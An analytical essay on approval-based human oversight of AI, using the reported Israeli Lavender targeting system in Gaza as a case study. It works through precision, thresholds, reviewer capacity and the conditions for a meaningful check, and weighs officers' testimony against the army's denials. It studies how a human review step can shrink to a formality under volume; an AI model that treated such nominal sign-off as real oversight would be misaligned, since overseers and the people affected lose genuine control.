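# Lavender as a case study in human oversight of AI: what volume and tempo do to an approval step

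## What it means to oversee AI by approving its recommendations

In approval-based oversight, an AI system picks out people, claims or actions, and a person must approve its recommendations before anything happens. Regulators, companies and armies all rely on this arrangement. It is hard to tell when the person's approval restrains the system and when it is only a formality.

The best-known dispute on this point concerns Lavender, an Israeli army system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, flagged suspected militants in Gaza for attack. In April 2024 the officers told reporters that human approval had shrunk to a check of about 20 seconds per person. The army denies this. Weighing the two accounts requires some defined terms, some arithmetic and a standard for a working check, which are easier to introduce with an office example than a wartime one.

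### Scores, thresholds and errors

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an everyday example in its draft guidance on automated decisions, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for arriving late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The software is a decision-support system, meaning that it ranks, flags or recommends but does not carry out the action itself. Each flag is a nomination, and the manager is the approver.

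The ICO treats this as meaningful human involvement, but much depends on what the manager does during the review. She might compare the clock data with the shift roster and ask the worker what happened, or she might just glance at the name and sign, and the form would look the same either way.

Suppose that, besides counting late arrivals, the software gives each of 1,000 employees a *score* from 0 to 100 for how strongly the data point to unexcused lateness. (All figures in this example are invented.) The employer picks a cut-off, the *threshold*, and the software nominates everyone above it. Suppose also that 100 of the employees actually deserve a warning.

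| Threshold | Nominations | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Aggregate error rate | Deserving cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 60 | 120 | 78 | 42 | 65% | 35% | 22 |

*Precision* is the share of nominations that are correct, and the *aggregate error rate* is the share that are wrong. The two always add up to 100 percent, and neither includes the people the software should have flagged but did not. Lowering the threshold catches more of those people but, in this example, also flags many more who did nothing wrong. It also makes any earlier measurement of precision out of date, because a figure of 80 percent at the higher threshold does not establish the precision at the lower one.

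With an aggregate error rate of 20 percent, the manager can expect about ten of the fifty files on her desk to be wrong, but she cannot identify them from that rate or from the fact that every employee scored above 80. To find them, she has to check the individual cases for details such as a swapped shift, a broken terminal or a hospital appointment.

The choice of threshold weighs far more when the consequence is an air strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, describes targeting software that attaches a likelihood to each identification. With a reliable system, Sylvia argues, a high threshold would reduce civilian deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one "could result in an effectively indiscriminate campaign against a population". (Military writers also speak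 of "precision munitions". They mean bombs that tend to hit the point someone aimed them at, which has no bearing on whether the right person was there.)

### How many cases people can check

Approvers have a limited number of hours, and that limits the number of cases they can examine:

*cases reviewed per day = approvers × working hours ÷ time per case*

An HR manager who spends three hours a day reviewing lateness flags, at 15 minutes each, can review 12. If the software nominates 50 employees a day, the employer has four options. It can add four more managers with three free hours each, let the backlog grow by 38 cases a day, raise the threshold so that the software nominates fewer people, or cut the manager's time on each case to 3.6 minutes. Any other remedy amounts to one of these. A better screen or a tidier file, for example, helps only by shortening the time a proper check takes.

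Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same limit as an inequality, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, some items go unreviewed or each gets a thinner review, and the chance of catching an error falls either way. Naito offers this as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it doesn't give a precise rate of decline. Naito cites some evidence for the direction from research on patent examiners, who are allotted fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

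Hiring more reviewers helps less than it seems to if the volume keeps growing. Naito shows that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year overtakes any capacity that grows by a fixed amount. At 30 percent annual growth, doubling the review staff once offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit, such as patent offices and academic journals, because nobody there controls the inflow. An employer with a clocking-in system does control it, and so does an army with its own targeting software, because whoever sets the threshold determines the number of nominations. Such an organisation may not expect the overload at first, but if it lasts, somebody has chosen to accept it.

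Of the four options, spending less time on each review is the easiest to take without noticing. New staff appear in the budget, a backlog appears in the queue, and a higher threshold produces fewer results, but a shorter review leaves the same number of signatures. It can even make the records look better. Suppose five managers at 15 minutes per case would catch nine of the ten wrong flags in a day's fifty, and one manager at 3.6 minutes would catch three. (These catch rates are also invented.) Refusals drop from nine a day to three, as they would if the software had improved, while wrongful warnings rise from one to seven. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, so undetected errors provide no feedback.

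An approver need not be lazy to check very little. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who review AI drafts while other work waits. The reviewer weighs the delay that each minute of checking causes elsewhere against the loss if an error slips through. Below a certain level of perceived risk, the best choice in the model is to spend no time on the draft. Above that level, the best review time rises only with the logarithm of the perceived risk. An approver therefore has more reason to sign without reading when delays to other work matter more, or when they believe the system is mostly right. This conclusion depends on how well the model describes real reviewers.

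Real organisations mix the options. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed code review at one company as the volume of proposed software changes outgrew the people available to review them. Waits grew first. At the peak, the slowest tenth of the changes that got a substantive human review took about 114 hours or more from start to finish. The company then let more changes bypass that review, and the share of accepted changes that received it fell from about 48 percent at its height to about 21 percent. This sequence is observational and the monthly figures are noisy, so other causes may have contributed. Skipping review for some cases cuts the reviewer's time on them to zero, and so does signing without reading where the rules require a signature on every case.

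### Four conditions for a check that matters

An approval step can improve outcomes only if the approver has evidence independent of the recommendation, enough time to examine that evidence, and the authority to refuse, and if a refusal reliably changes what happens. If any of these conditions is missing, the step is a nominal check, meaning a required human step that can hardly change the outcome.

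Versions of this list appear in quite different sources. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that to reduce risk, an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) starts from the laws of war and concludes that a commander must have training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment.

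*Independent evidence.* A manager who checks a flag by rereading the clock data is using the same data as the software, so if the terminal was broken she will repeat the software's mistake. The roster, or a conversation with the worker, could show that the flag is wrong. Independence also depends on whether she sees the flag before the other evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that agree with it. This is part of a wider tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

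The time a real check takes depends on what the approver has to find out, so no fixed minimum applies to every case. Sterz and colleagues accept that a worker who presses the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone has exercised real oversight, because the danger is in plain view and the remedy is obvious. Deciding whether a person deserves a warning, let alone whether he is a combatant, requires gathering facts that are not on the screen.

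*Authority to refuse.* An approver may have this authority on paper but not in practice. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, notes that people hesitate to override a system when they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who must file a report after overriding the system, and who may let a bad output stand if they doubt that their explanation will satisfy anyone. The EDPS cites the police force in Durham, England, which in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove that their review was empty, since they might have had good reasons to agree with a good tool. An approval rate is informative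 only when compared with the system's error rate. A manager who approves all fifty flags from software with 80 percent precision has let about ten mistakes through, whereas careful review of software that is right 99 times in 100 would also result in near-total approval.

*Refusals that change what happens.* Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. In the office, the manager's refusal would be a pseudo-option if the software flagged the same worker again the next morning and a colleague signed. The ICO wants the human involvement to come before the employer applies the decision, while the manager can still alter it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual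 had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

An organisation has to provide these four conditions, but they do not guarantee a good check. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the approver, and a person with evidence, time and power may still approve everything out of boredom or indifference. The conditions do affect whether an approver can be blamed. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. An approver without the first two could not have prevented the outcome, even though her signature makes her look responsible for it.

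A serious objection to this argument is that if the software makes fewer mistakes than the manager would, approving its recommendations without scrutiny may do no harm, while checking them conscientiously may do some by overturning correct flags. Naito replies that where errors are severe, what matters is their absolute number. If the error rate halves but four times as many people are nominated, twice as many suffer a mistake. This reply works only if the increase in volume outweighs the gain in accuracy, which is a matter of fact in each case. Even where the objection succeeds, it is an argument for letting the software decide and saying so, and gives no reason to describe the result as human oversight.

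### The war in Gaza and the reporters

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel in which the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Israel responded with an air campaign and then a ground invasion, and the war has killed tens of thousands of Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry. The Israeli army (the Israel Defense Forces) gets much of its information from Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit that intercepts communications and analyses data on a large scale. Sylvia describes the intelligence network over Gaza as one of the densest in any modern conflict, and judges that people could not have sorted the raw data by hand.

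The officers' account of Lavender appeared in +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and in its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Most of what outsiders know about the approval step comes from that reporting and the army's replies to it. Sylvia sharply criticizes the army's conduct but calls the reported facts contentious, and thinks outsiders cannot fully judge them unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

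## What officers said about Lavender and what the army denies

The officers describe a change of policy. In earlier wars, according to *‘Lavender’* by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), the army limited strikes on homes to senior commanders, because such strikes often kill whole families. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find his address and contact details, and finally confirm in real time that he was at home. The army uses the term *incrimination* for establishing that a person is a militant whom it may attack. The list held only a few dozen commanders, so intelligence staff could do this work case by case.

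The officers said that after 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target of this kind, regardless of rank. The list grew from dozens to tens of thousands, and Israel did not know who most of the added people were. B., the senior officer whom Abraham quotes most, said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

In a 2021 book published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", the commander of Unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and proposed software that could produce tens of thousands of them. Five people in the unit confirmed to Abraham that the commander was the author. He still wanted people to decide whether to attack, but he counted their approval as part of the bottleneck, so they would have to decide faster for the software to help.

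### From surveillance data to a strike

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software identified characteristics these people shared and looked for them in the rest of the population.

This method is better supported than most of the account because an army officer described a very similar one in a lecture. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel presented a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Abraham does not report that the colonel named Lavender,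 and writes that the army developed Lavender for the current war, so the lecture may have been about a predecessor.

A single source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. If he is right, some of the errors began before anyone set a threshold. Software that learns from the phone habits of rescue workers will give high scores to other civilians with similar habits. A reviewer who applies the same loose definition of "Hamas operative" will see nothing wrong with the result.

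Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to Abraham's sources. It is less clear what raised a score. Abraham's examples, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, come from the commander's book, which does not mention Lavender by name.

The colonel said in his lecture that the unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, and he stressed that people make the decisions in the end. B. said that Lavender's threshold changed and that the number of nominations changed with it. Four officers said that about 37,000 people were marked, a figure B. described as the peak. This is the number of nominations at one threshold setting, and it does not show how many of those people the army attacked or how many were militants.

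The officers said that about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of Lavender's nominations for accuracy, the army allowed them to adopt the nominations without examining the raw intelligence. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining check was that the person was a man. Abraham attributes this check to his sources in general, but only B. gave the figure of "20 seconds".

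The army then had to find the man. Abraham's sources described several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", that track thousands of people at once and alert a targeting officer when one of them enters his family's house. In the first two weeks of the war, officers entered several thousand people into them, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said the list later included everyone Lavender had marked. Another said fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track, and that he had once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative. Each of these last two claims comes from only one officer, but both matter for oversight because adding a man's name was already a large part of the decision to kill him, since a bombing could follow as soon as he came home.

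An alert did not guarantee that the man was in the house. Abraham reports that the army several times struck a house, usually at night, when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time that he was there.

Before a strike, officers needed a *collateral damage estimate*, the number of civilians the army expected the strike to kill or harm. Software calculated how many people were in each house, but according to Abraham, its calculations were inaccurate. Two officers said the army had decided in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept for a junior militant. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on these men, to save its more expensive ones. One of them said the army therefore did not strike junior targets in high-rise buildings, where it would have needed a more expensive bomb.

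The officers gave the least detail about the final approval. B. said that if the system flagged someone and a check confirmed he was male, there was permission to bomb him, subject to the collateral damage estimate. Another source claimed to have personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Neither made clear which commander, if any, looked at the case afterwards, and the army's defence concentrates on that stage.

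Lavender marks people, while the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures. The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), openly describe the Gospel as a tool that combines data from separate sources and suggests objects for an analyst to research. It has been in operational use since 2021. The analyst must examine the sources behind each suggestion, and other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Under this wording, an analyst could check a suggestion using only the data the software used. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post, for a December 2024 investigation that also ran in the NZ Herald, that the Gospel refilled the army's stock of targets quickly enough for the bombing to continue without interruption. Sylvia writes in his RUSI commentary that he at first thought the Gospel had a more limited role in targeting, and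 that later reports on systems such as Lavender challenged many assumptions.

### The army's written procedure

The army's fullest account of Lavender is a page it published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. The IDF calls Lavender "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a militant whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must make the identification, under a standing procedure that binds all intelligence officers, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals. The IDF says each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

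The army has kept to the main points of this account since the first reports. In April 2024 its spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that every target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander (UPI, 2024). In a statement to the Guardian, the army also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

This procedure has two separate approvals. An intelligence officer who approves a *target* accepts that a person belongs to an armed group, while a commander who approves a *strike* decides to attack that person at a particular time and place, with a particular weapon and particular people nearby.

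According to the army's page, the commander considers operational, policy, humanitarian and legal matters and receives intelligence about the target. The army does not say whether he re-examines the evidence that the target is a militant. If he does not, nobody after the intelligence officer is likely to catch a mistaken identity, however carefully the commander weighs the harm to others in the house. When that happens, his estimate of civilian harm will also be too low, because the civilian mistaken for a militant is counted as the target.

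### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the army's and the officers' statements seem to conflict but can both be true. Lavender could be a database, as the army says, and still hold a score for each person in it. The army insists that Lavender is not a list of *confirmed* militants, which is compatible with the officers' claim that it listed *suspected* ones. UPI could not see what distinction Shoshani was drawing, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The army also maintains that Lavender generates no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach. B. described Lavender finding junior militants whom nobody had been tracking, but an analyst with unlimited time might have found each of them in the same data. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris that tries to reconcile the two accounts, notes that the army does not appear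 to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

A written procedure does not show that every officer followed it. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) reported that some units considered a person a confirmed militant if he was simply listed on Lavender. The IDF (2025) replied that it did not know of any such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It suggested that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. On this evidence, analysts in some units may have examined each case as the rules required while those in other units did not.

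But this explanation resolves only part of the conflict. The officers Abraham interviewed described general permission from the army to adopt Lavender's nominations, rather than a lapse. Such permission contradicts a binding rule that an analyst must examine every case. The permission and the rule could both have existed if someone below the top of the army gave the permission and the leadership never heard of it, but that would be surprising for a change that, by the officers' account, covered tens of thousands of people.

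The denial of April 2024 is even harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Col. Yoav had described a system that scores people by how likely they are to be militants, and such a score is a prediction about whether someone is a militant. The army might mean that it had stopped using that system, or it might not regard a measure of similarity as a prediction. The denials on the updated page are narrower. The army says there that its tools do not select targets "autonomously" or serve as the sole basis for a decision, which could be true even if the tools score people.

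The army's rules require an analyst to verify that the person meets the legal definition of a target. An officer who listens to a man's voice is, strictly speaking, using information beyond the listing, but this checks only the man's sex and does not show that he is a fighter. If B. described his work accurately, he did not follow the procedure that the army says was binding.

The two sides may also be talking about different months. The officers' strongest claims concern the first weeks of the war. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece of 6 November 2026, points out that Abraham's own article of April 2024 described the mass production of junior targets as over. It adds that the New York Times had documented a significant tightening of the rules from early November 2023. The army's page describes the procedure in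 the present tense. It says the army updates the procedure "as needed" but gives no dates for the revisions, so it does not establish what was required in October 2023. In its January 2025 reply, the army acknowledged that it had adjusted its operational regulations after the Hamas attack but insisted that commanders' duties under the law of war had not changed.

### What the anonymous testimony can support

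All six of Abraham's sources served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Because he withheld their names, outsiders cannot examine what each of them was in a position to know. The army makes the same complaint about the officers who spoke to the New York Times. Some details also come from fewer than six sources. Four officers supported the figure of 37,000, but B. alone described the 20 seconds and provided most of the detail about the changing threshold. If he exaggerated, the best-known part of the story is wrong, even if the rest is accurate.

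B. defended the statistical approach, which he trusted more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he was not trying to expose a scandal. In *+972 and Local Call*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Abraham says some military sources are whistleblowers and others speak openly because they feel that all actions in the war are justified. A source who approves of a practice has less reason to invent details that embarrass the army, though he may still exaggerate how efficient the practice was.

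Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's April 2024 report is not separate confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the army's digital tools that September and found it impossible to document when and where the army was using them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

The New York Times investigated separately, interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets, according to a wire report carried by Country News. The finding about Lavender came from three officers. The army drew attention to how few they were, but that proportion means little because many of the others interviewed may never have worked on identifying people. The three officers' accounts are the best support for Abraham's central claim, although some of the officers may also have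 spoken to him. Their accounts do not establish how common the practice was, and the army noted that the newspaper had not presented it as a general trend.

The newspaper's wider findings support the background to Abraham's story more than the details of the human check. According to GDN Online's summary, it found that an order at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours. The rules then therefore allowed such strikes whether or not software had found the target.

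### The documentary NAZA

The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor and produced by the Guardian. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. All appear anonymously.

Only part of the film concerns Lavender. *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, a critical analysis of the film in The Times of Israel, reports that an interviewee puts the system's margin of error at 15 percent. He also claims that Lavender identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members, and that it "certainly" recommended thousands of people who were not members. If each number belonged to one person and 15 percent were wrong, Lavender would have misidentified 9,000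 to 10,500 people (this range is calculated here and does not come from the film).

These figures differ from those Abraham reported in 2024, which were 10 percent and 37,000 people. The difference alone does not discredit either set, because one person can have several phones, and a different threshold would change both the number of nominations and the error rate. But since the figures may come from different dates and settings, one set cannot be used to confirm the other.

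The same interviewee describes a strike, based on Lavender's analysis, that killed an elderly woman and her family. If Lavender had marked the woman herself, the check that officers described in 2024, which was meant to confirm that a target was male, would also have failed. The film gives no date, location or second source for the strike, so outsiders cannot verify what happened.

The Times of Israel makes other criticisms of the film. The film does not give most speakers' military roles, and its 24 interviewees talk about different subjects, so their number does not show how many support any one claim. Some English subtitles are stronger than the Hebrew. For example, a soldier's remark that a man and his entire family are at home becomes a statement that they will die. The filmmakers also did not ask the army for comment before publication. Abraham's 2024 article, however, did include the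 army's denial.

The 24 interviewees also can't be added to the earlier six to make 30 witnesses, because the same people may appear in both groups. Abraham and Szor say they published some of the testimony almost immediately in earlier reports. *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*, an NPR review on the website of the American public radio station WBOI, also notes that much of the reporting had already appeared elsewhere.

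The army first responded in mid-September, before it had seen the whole film. It rejected one interviewee's claim about a strike expected to kill 500 civilians and said that nobody could independently verify his service or role, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The army published a ten-page reply on 1 October, after a representative had attended a screening in Italy. It repeated that Lavender is a database to assist analysts. According to Emanuel Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, it also argued that the interviewees usually describe only the "limited, initial stages" of a much longer process.

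The Guardian stood by the film the same day. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) quotes the Guardian's statement that the interviewees included people who had worked in intelligence, operations and final authorisation, not just junior officers from the early stages. The agency notes that the army had not called all 24 junior. The Guardian also cited more than 100 sources over three years, including senior commanders involved in authorising strikes. *El equipo de 'NAZA' habló con más de 100 fuentes* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, adds that the Guardian's checks included leaked classified documents and detailed verification of particular attacks. Neither report quotes the Guardian on which claims the documents support, so readers have to rely on its editors for that.

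The Jewish Chronicle's opinion piece argues that this reply misses the point, because even if some interviewees took part in final authorisation, they may not be the ones who talk about approved strikes in the film. This is a good argument against claims about what commanders approved, such as the strike with 500 expected deaths. It is much weaker against the claims about Lavender, which concern how the army identified people as militants. That is intelligence work, so if analysts adopted nominations without examining them, intelligence officers are the people most likely to know. Their testimony about this work is no less direct if the army calls it an initial stage.

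The table sets out how much support each of the main claims has.

| Claim | Source | Army's response | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scored people by their likeness to known militants | Abraham's sources | Lavender is a database, and the army uses no AI that predicts who is a terrorist | Col. Yoav's lecture and slides, possibly about an earlier system |
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists | None known for the figure |
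| Officers could treat a listing as confirmation | Abraham's sources | This would breach protocol, and the army knows of no such cases | Three officers who spoke to The New York Times, about some units |
| A check on a junior target took about 20 seconds | B. alone | An analyst must examine each case independently | None known for the figure |
| Officers tracked marked men to their homes and bombed them there | Abraham's sources and interviewees in *NAZA* | The army rejects the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes | The New York Times on permission for strikes at home, but not on the tracking software |
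| After the check on sex, only a collateral damage estimate stood between a listing and permission to bomb | B. | A commander decides on each strike after an individual assessment | None known |

The army could answer much of this with figures from its own records, such as how many of the people in Lavender its analysts rejected in October and November 2023, and on what evidence, but its page contains no such figures. According to Ynet's *IDF*, the army has claimed that later in the war it turned down hundreds of proposed targets in Gaza to protect civilians and hostages. If so, the approval step did change some outcomes in that period. But a commander who refuses a strike because of the people nearby may still accept without question that the target is a militant. The number of refusals is also hard to interpret without knowing how many targets were proposed.

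## The 90 percent accuracy figure and how it replaced individual checks

The officers say Lavender was only an auxiliary tool in the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, Abraham reports, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

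Testing a sample is an ordinary way to estimate precision. But if the officers are right, the army then took the unusual step of using the average from a few hundred checks instead of checking tens of thousands of other people individually.

### What the staff measured

Abraham gives the sample size only as "several hundred". He does not report which threshold was used, what evidence the staff consulted or how they counted doubtful cases. If they relied on the same phone data as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. The people who judged the result also seem to have belonged to the intelligence service. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site relaying the Guardian's account, attributes the 90 percent conclusion to the intelligence unit.

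The Pakistani newspaper Dawn cites reports that the army "fine-tuned" the software's parameters, and a source who put its accuracy at about 90 percent. If staff tuned the software on the same people they later used to test it, the figure overstates its accuracy on other people. Published sources don't establish whether they did.

It is also unclear what counted as a correct nomination. Abraham writes that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", but later in the same article he describes the other 10 percent as people who were not in Hamas's military wing at all. Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer or a ministry clerk could pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and found 270 affiliated with Hamas, of whom 30 worked for its police or its ministries. Precision would then be 90 percent for affiliation but only 80 percent for membership of the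 military wing, and the error rate would double from 10 to 20 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

People had to check the software's results by hand because of how it learns. Human Rights Watch identifies the method in Col. Yoav's lecture as *positive-unlabeled learning*. A spam filter usually learns from messages that people have marked as spam and messages they have marked as legitimate. In positive-unlabeled learning, the developers have only one marked set. They give the software a list of known militants and a much larger group of unlabeled people, which includes both civilians and militants the army has not yet found. Someone in the larger group who gets a high score may be a newly discovered militant or a wrongly scored civilian, and nobody can tell which from the training data.

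Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender in June 2026, are more definite. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Rehak says the system uses this method and learned from only "a few actually confirmed cases". Those cases may also have been atypical. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so the known militants probably included too few of the junior members the army now wanted to find.

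According to Rehak, Lavender's score is a measure of statistical likeness converted to a scale of 1 to 100. The NZ Herald article instead describes it as a percentage for how likely someone is to belong to a militant group. If Rehak is right, a score of 80 does not mean a man has an 80 percent chance of being a militant, and nobody could know the actual chance without checking a number of people with similar scores.

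The army denies that it approved nominations on the basis of an average accuracy rate. In September 2026 it said that "human personnel only" selected and approved strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. If analysts did examine every case, the 10 percent error rate applies to the list before their review, and they could have removed many of the errors before anyone ordered a strike.

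### From a few hundred people to 37,000

Suppose the staff checked 300 people and found that Lavender had marked 270 of them correctly. A different random sample would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 270 out of 300, the interval runs from about 86 to 93 percent. If the same precision applied to all 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak, it would have marked between 2,600 and 5,100 of them wrongly.

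The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes that fit the description "several hundred". The sample sizes are invented for illustration, and the officers did not report these calculations.

| People checked | Found correct | 95 percent interval | Wrong people among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% | 2,400–5,500 |
| 300 | 270 | 86–93% | 2,600–5,100 |
| 800 | 720 | 88–92% | 3,000–4,500 |

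A larger sample narrows the range, but the middle stays at 3,700. These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are valid only if the checkers were always right and the sample came from the same list, at the same threshold, as the people the army later attacked.

Checkers' mistakes could easily distort the figure more than sampling error does. If they accepted a third of the wrong nominations and rejected no correct ones, a measured precision of 90 percent would mean a true precision of 85 percent. About 5,550 of the 37,000 nominations would then be wrong, more than the upper end of the range for a sample of 300. Checking more people in the same way would not reveal this error.

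### How a lower threshold changes the figure

B. said that when the army ran short of targets and was under pressure to find more, it lowered the score threshold for attacking people. Each reduction added people who resembled known militants less closely than those already on the list. If the score helped identify militants at all, the added people were more likely to be civilians.

Take a list of 10,000 nominations with 90 percent precision. It contains 9,000 militants and 1,000 people marked by mistake. The army lowers the threshold and gets another 10,000 nominations, of which 60 percent are correct. (Again, these figures are an illustration.)

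| | Nominations | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Added at the lower threshold | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Combined list | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 75% |

The list has doubled, but the number of errors has grown fivefold. An officer who still believed the 90 percent figure would expect 2,000 errors on the combined list, when there are 5,000. His estimate would be least accurate for the newly added people, four in ten of whom are listed in error.

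Precision can also drop while the threshold stays the same. Suppose the original 10,000 people consist of 5,000 high scorers with 97 percent precision and 5,000 lower scorers with 83 percent, for an average of 90 percent. If the army attacks the high scorers first, 17 percent of the people left on the list are misidentified.

B. described a second way to get more nominations, which was to define "Hamas operative" more broadly. When the definition was broadened, he said, Lavender began to list civil defence workers and police officers, who helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. A broader definition also changes what a checker counts as an error. If civil defence workers count as operatives, a new sample could again show 90 percent accuracy even though the share of civilians on the list had risen.

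Sampling can still be useful if it is repeated. A factory that buys parts in bulk often tests a sample from each delivery instead of relying on last month's result. The army could have checked a few hundred new nominations whenever it moved the threshold, since its staff had already done this once in the opening weeks of the war. Abraham refers to "internal checks" but describes only one sample, so there may have been others.

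### Comparing the list with the number of militants

At 90 percent accuracy, 33,300 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked would have been militants. Israeli officials commonly put Hamas's military wing at about 30,000 fighters before the war, and estimates for Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whose members Lavender was also meant to find, add several thousand. These estimates are rough, but they give an upper limit on how many militants Lavender could have marked correctly.

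If Gaza had 30,000 militants in all, precision on a list of 37,000 could not exceed 81 percent, even if the list included every one of them. With 35,000 militants, 90 percent precision would be possible, but Lavender would have had to identify 95 percent of them, which would be extraordinary.

The numbers are easier to reconcile if the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas in a loose sense. As Gaza's government, Hamas employed tens of thousands of people besides its fighters, so a list that includes 33,300 affiliated people is quite believable. In that case, many of them may have been civilians.

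Another possible explanation, which does not involve a loose test, is that the sample came from a shorter list, made at a stricter threshold than the one that produced the peak of 37,000. The officers gave both figures but did not claim that 90 percent of the 37,000 were correct. Commentators who multiply the two, as the calculations above do, assume that precision stayed constant as the list grew. The comparison with militant numbers gives reason to doubt that assumption.

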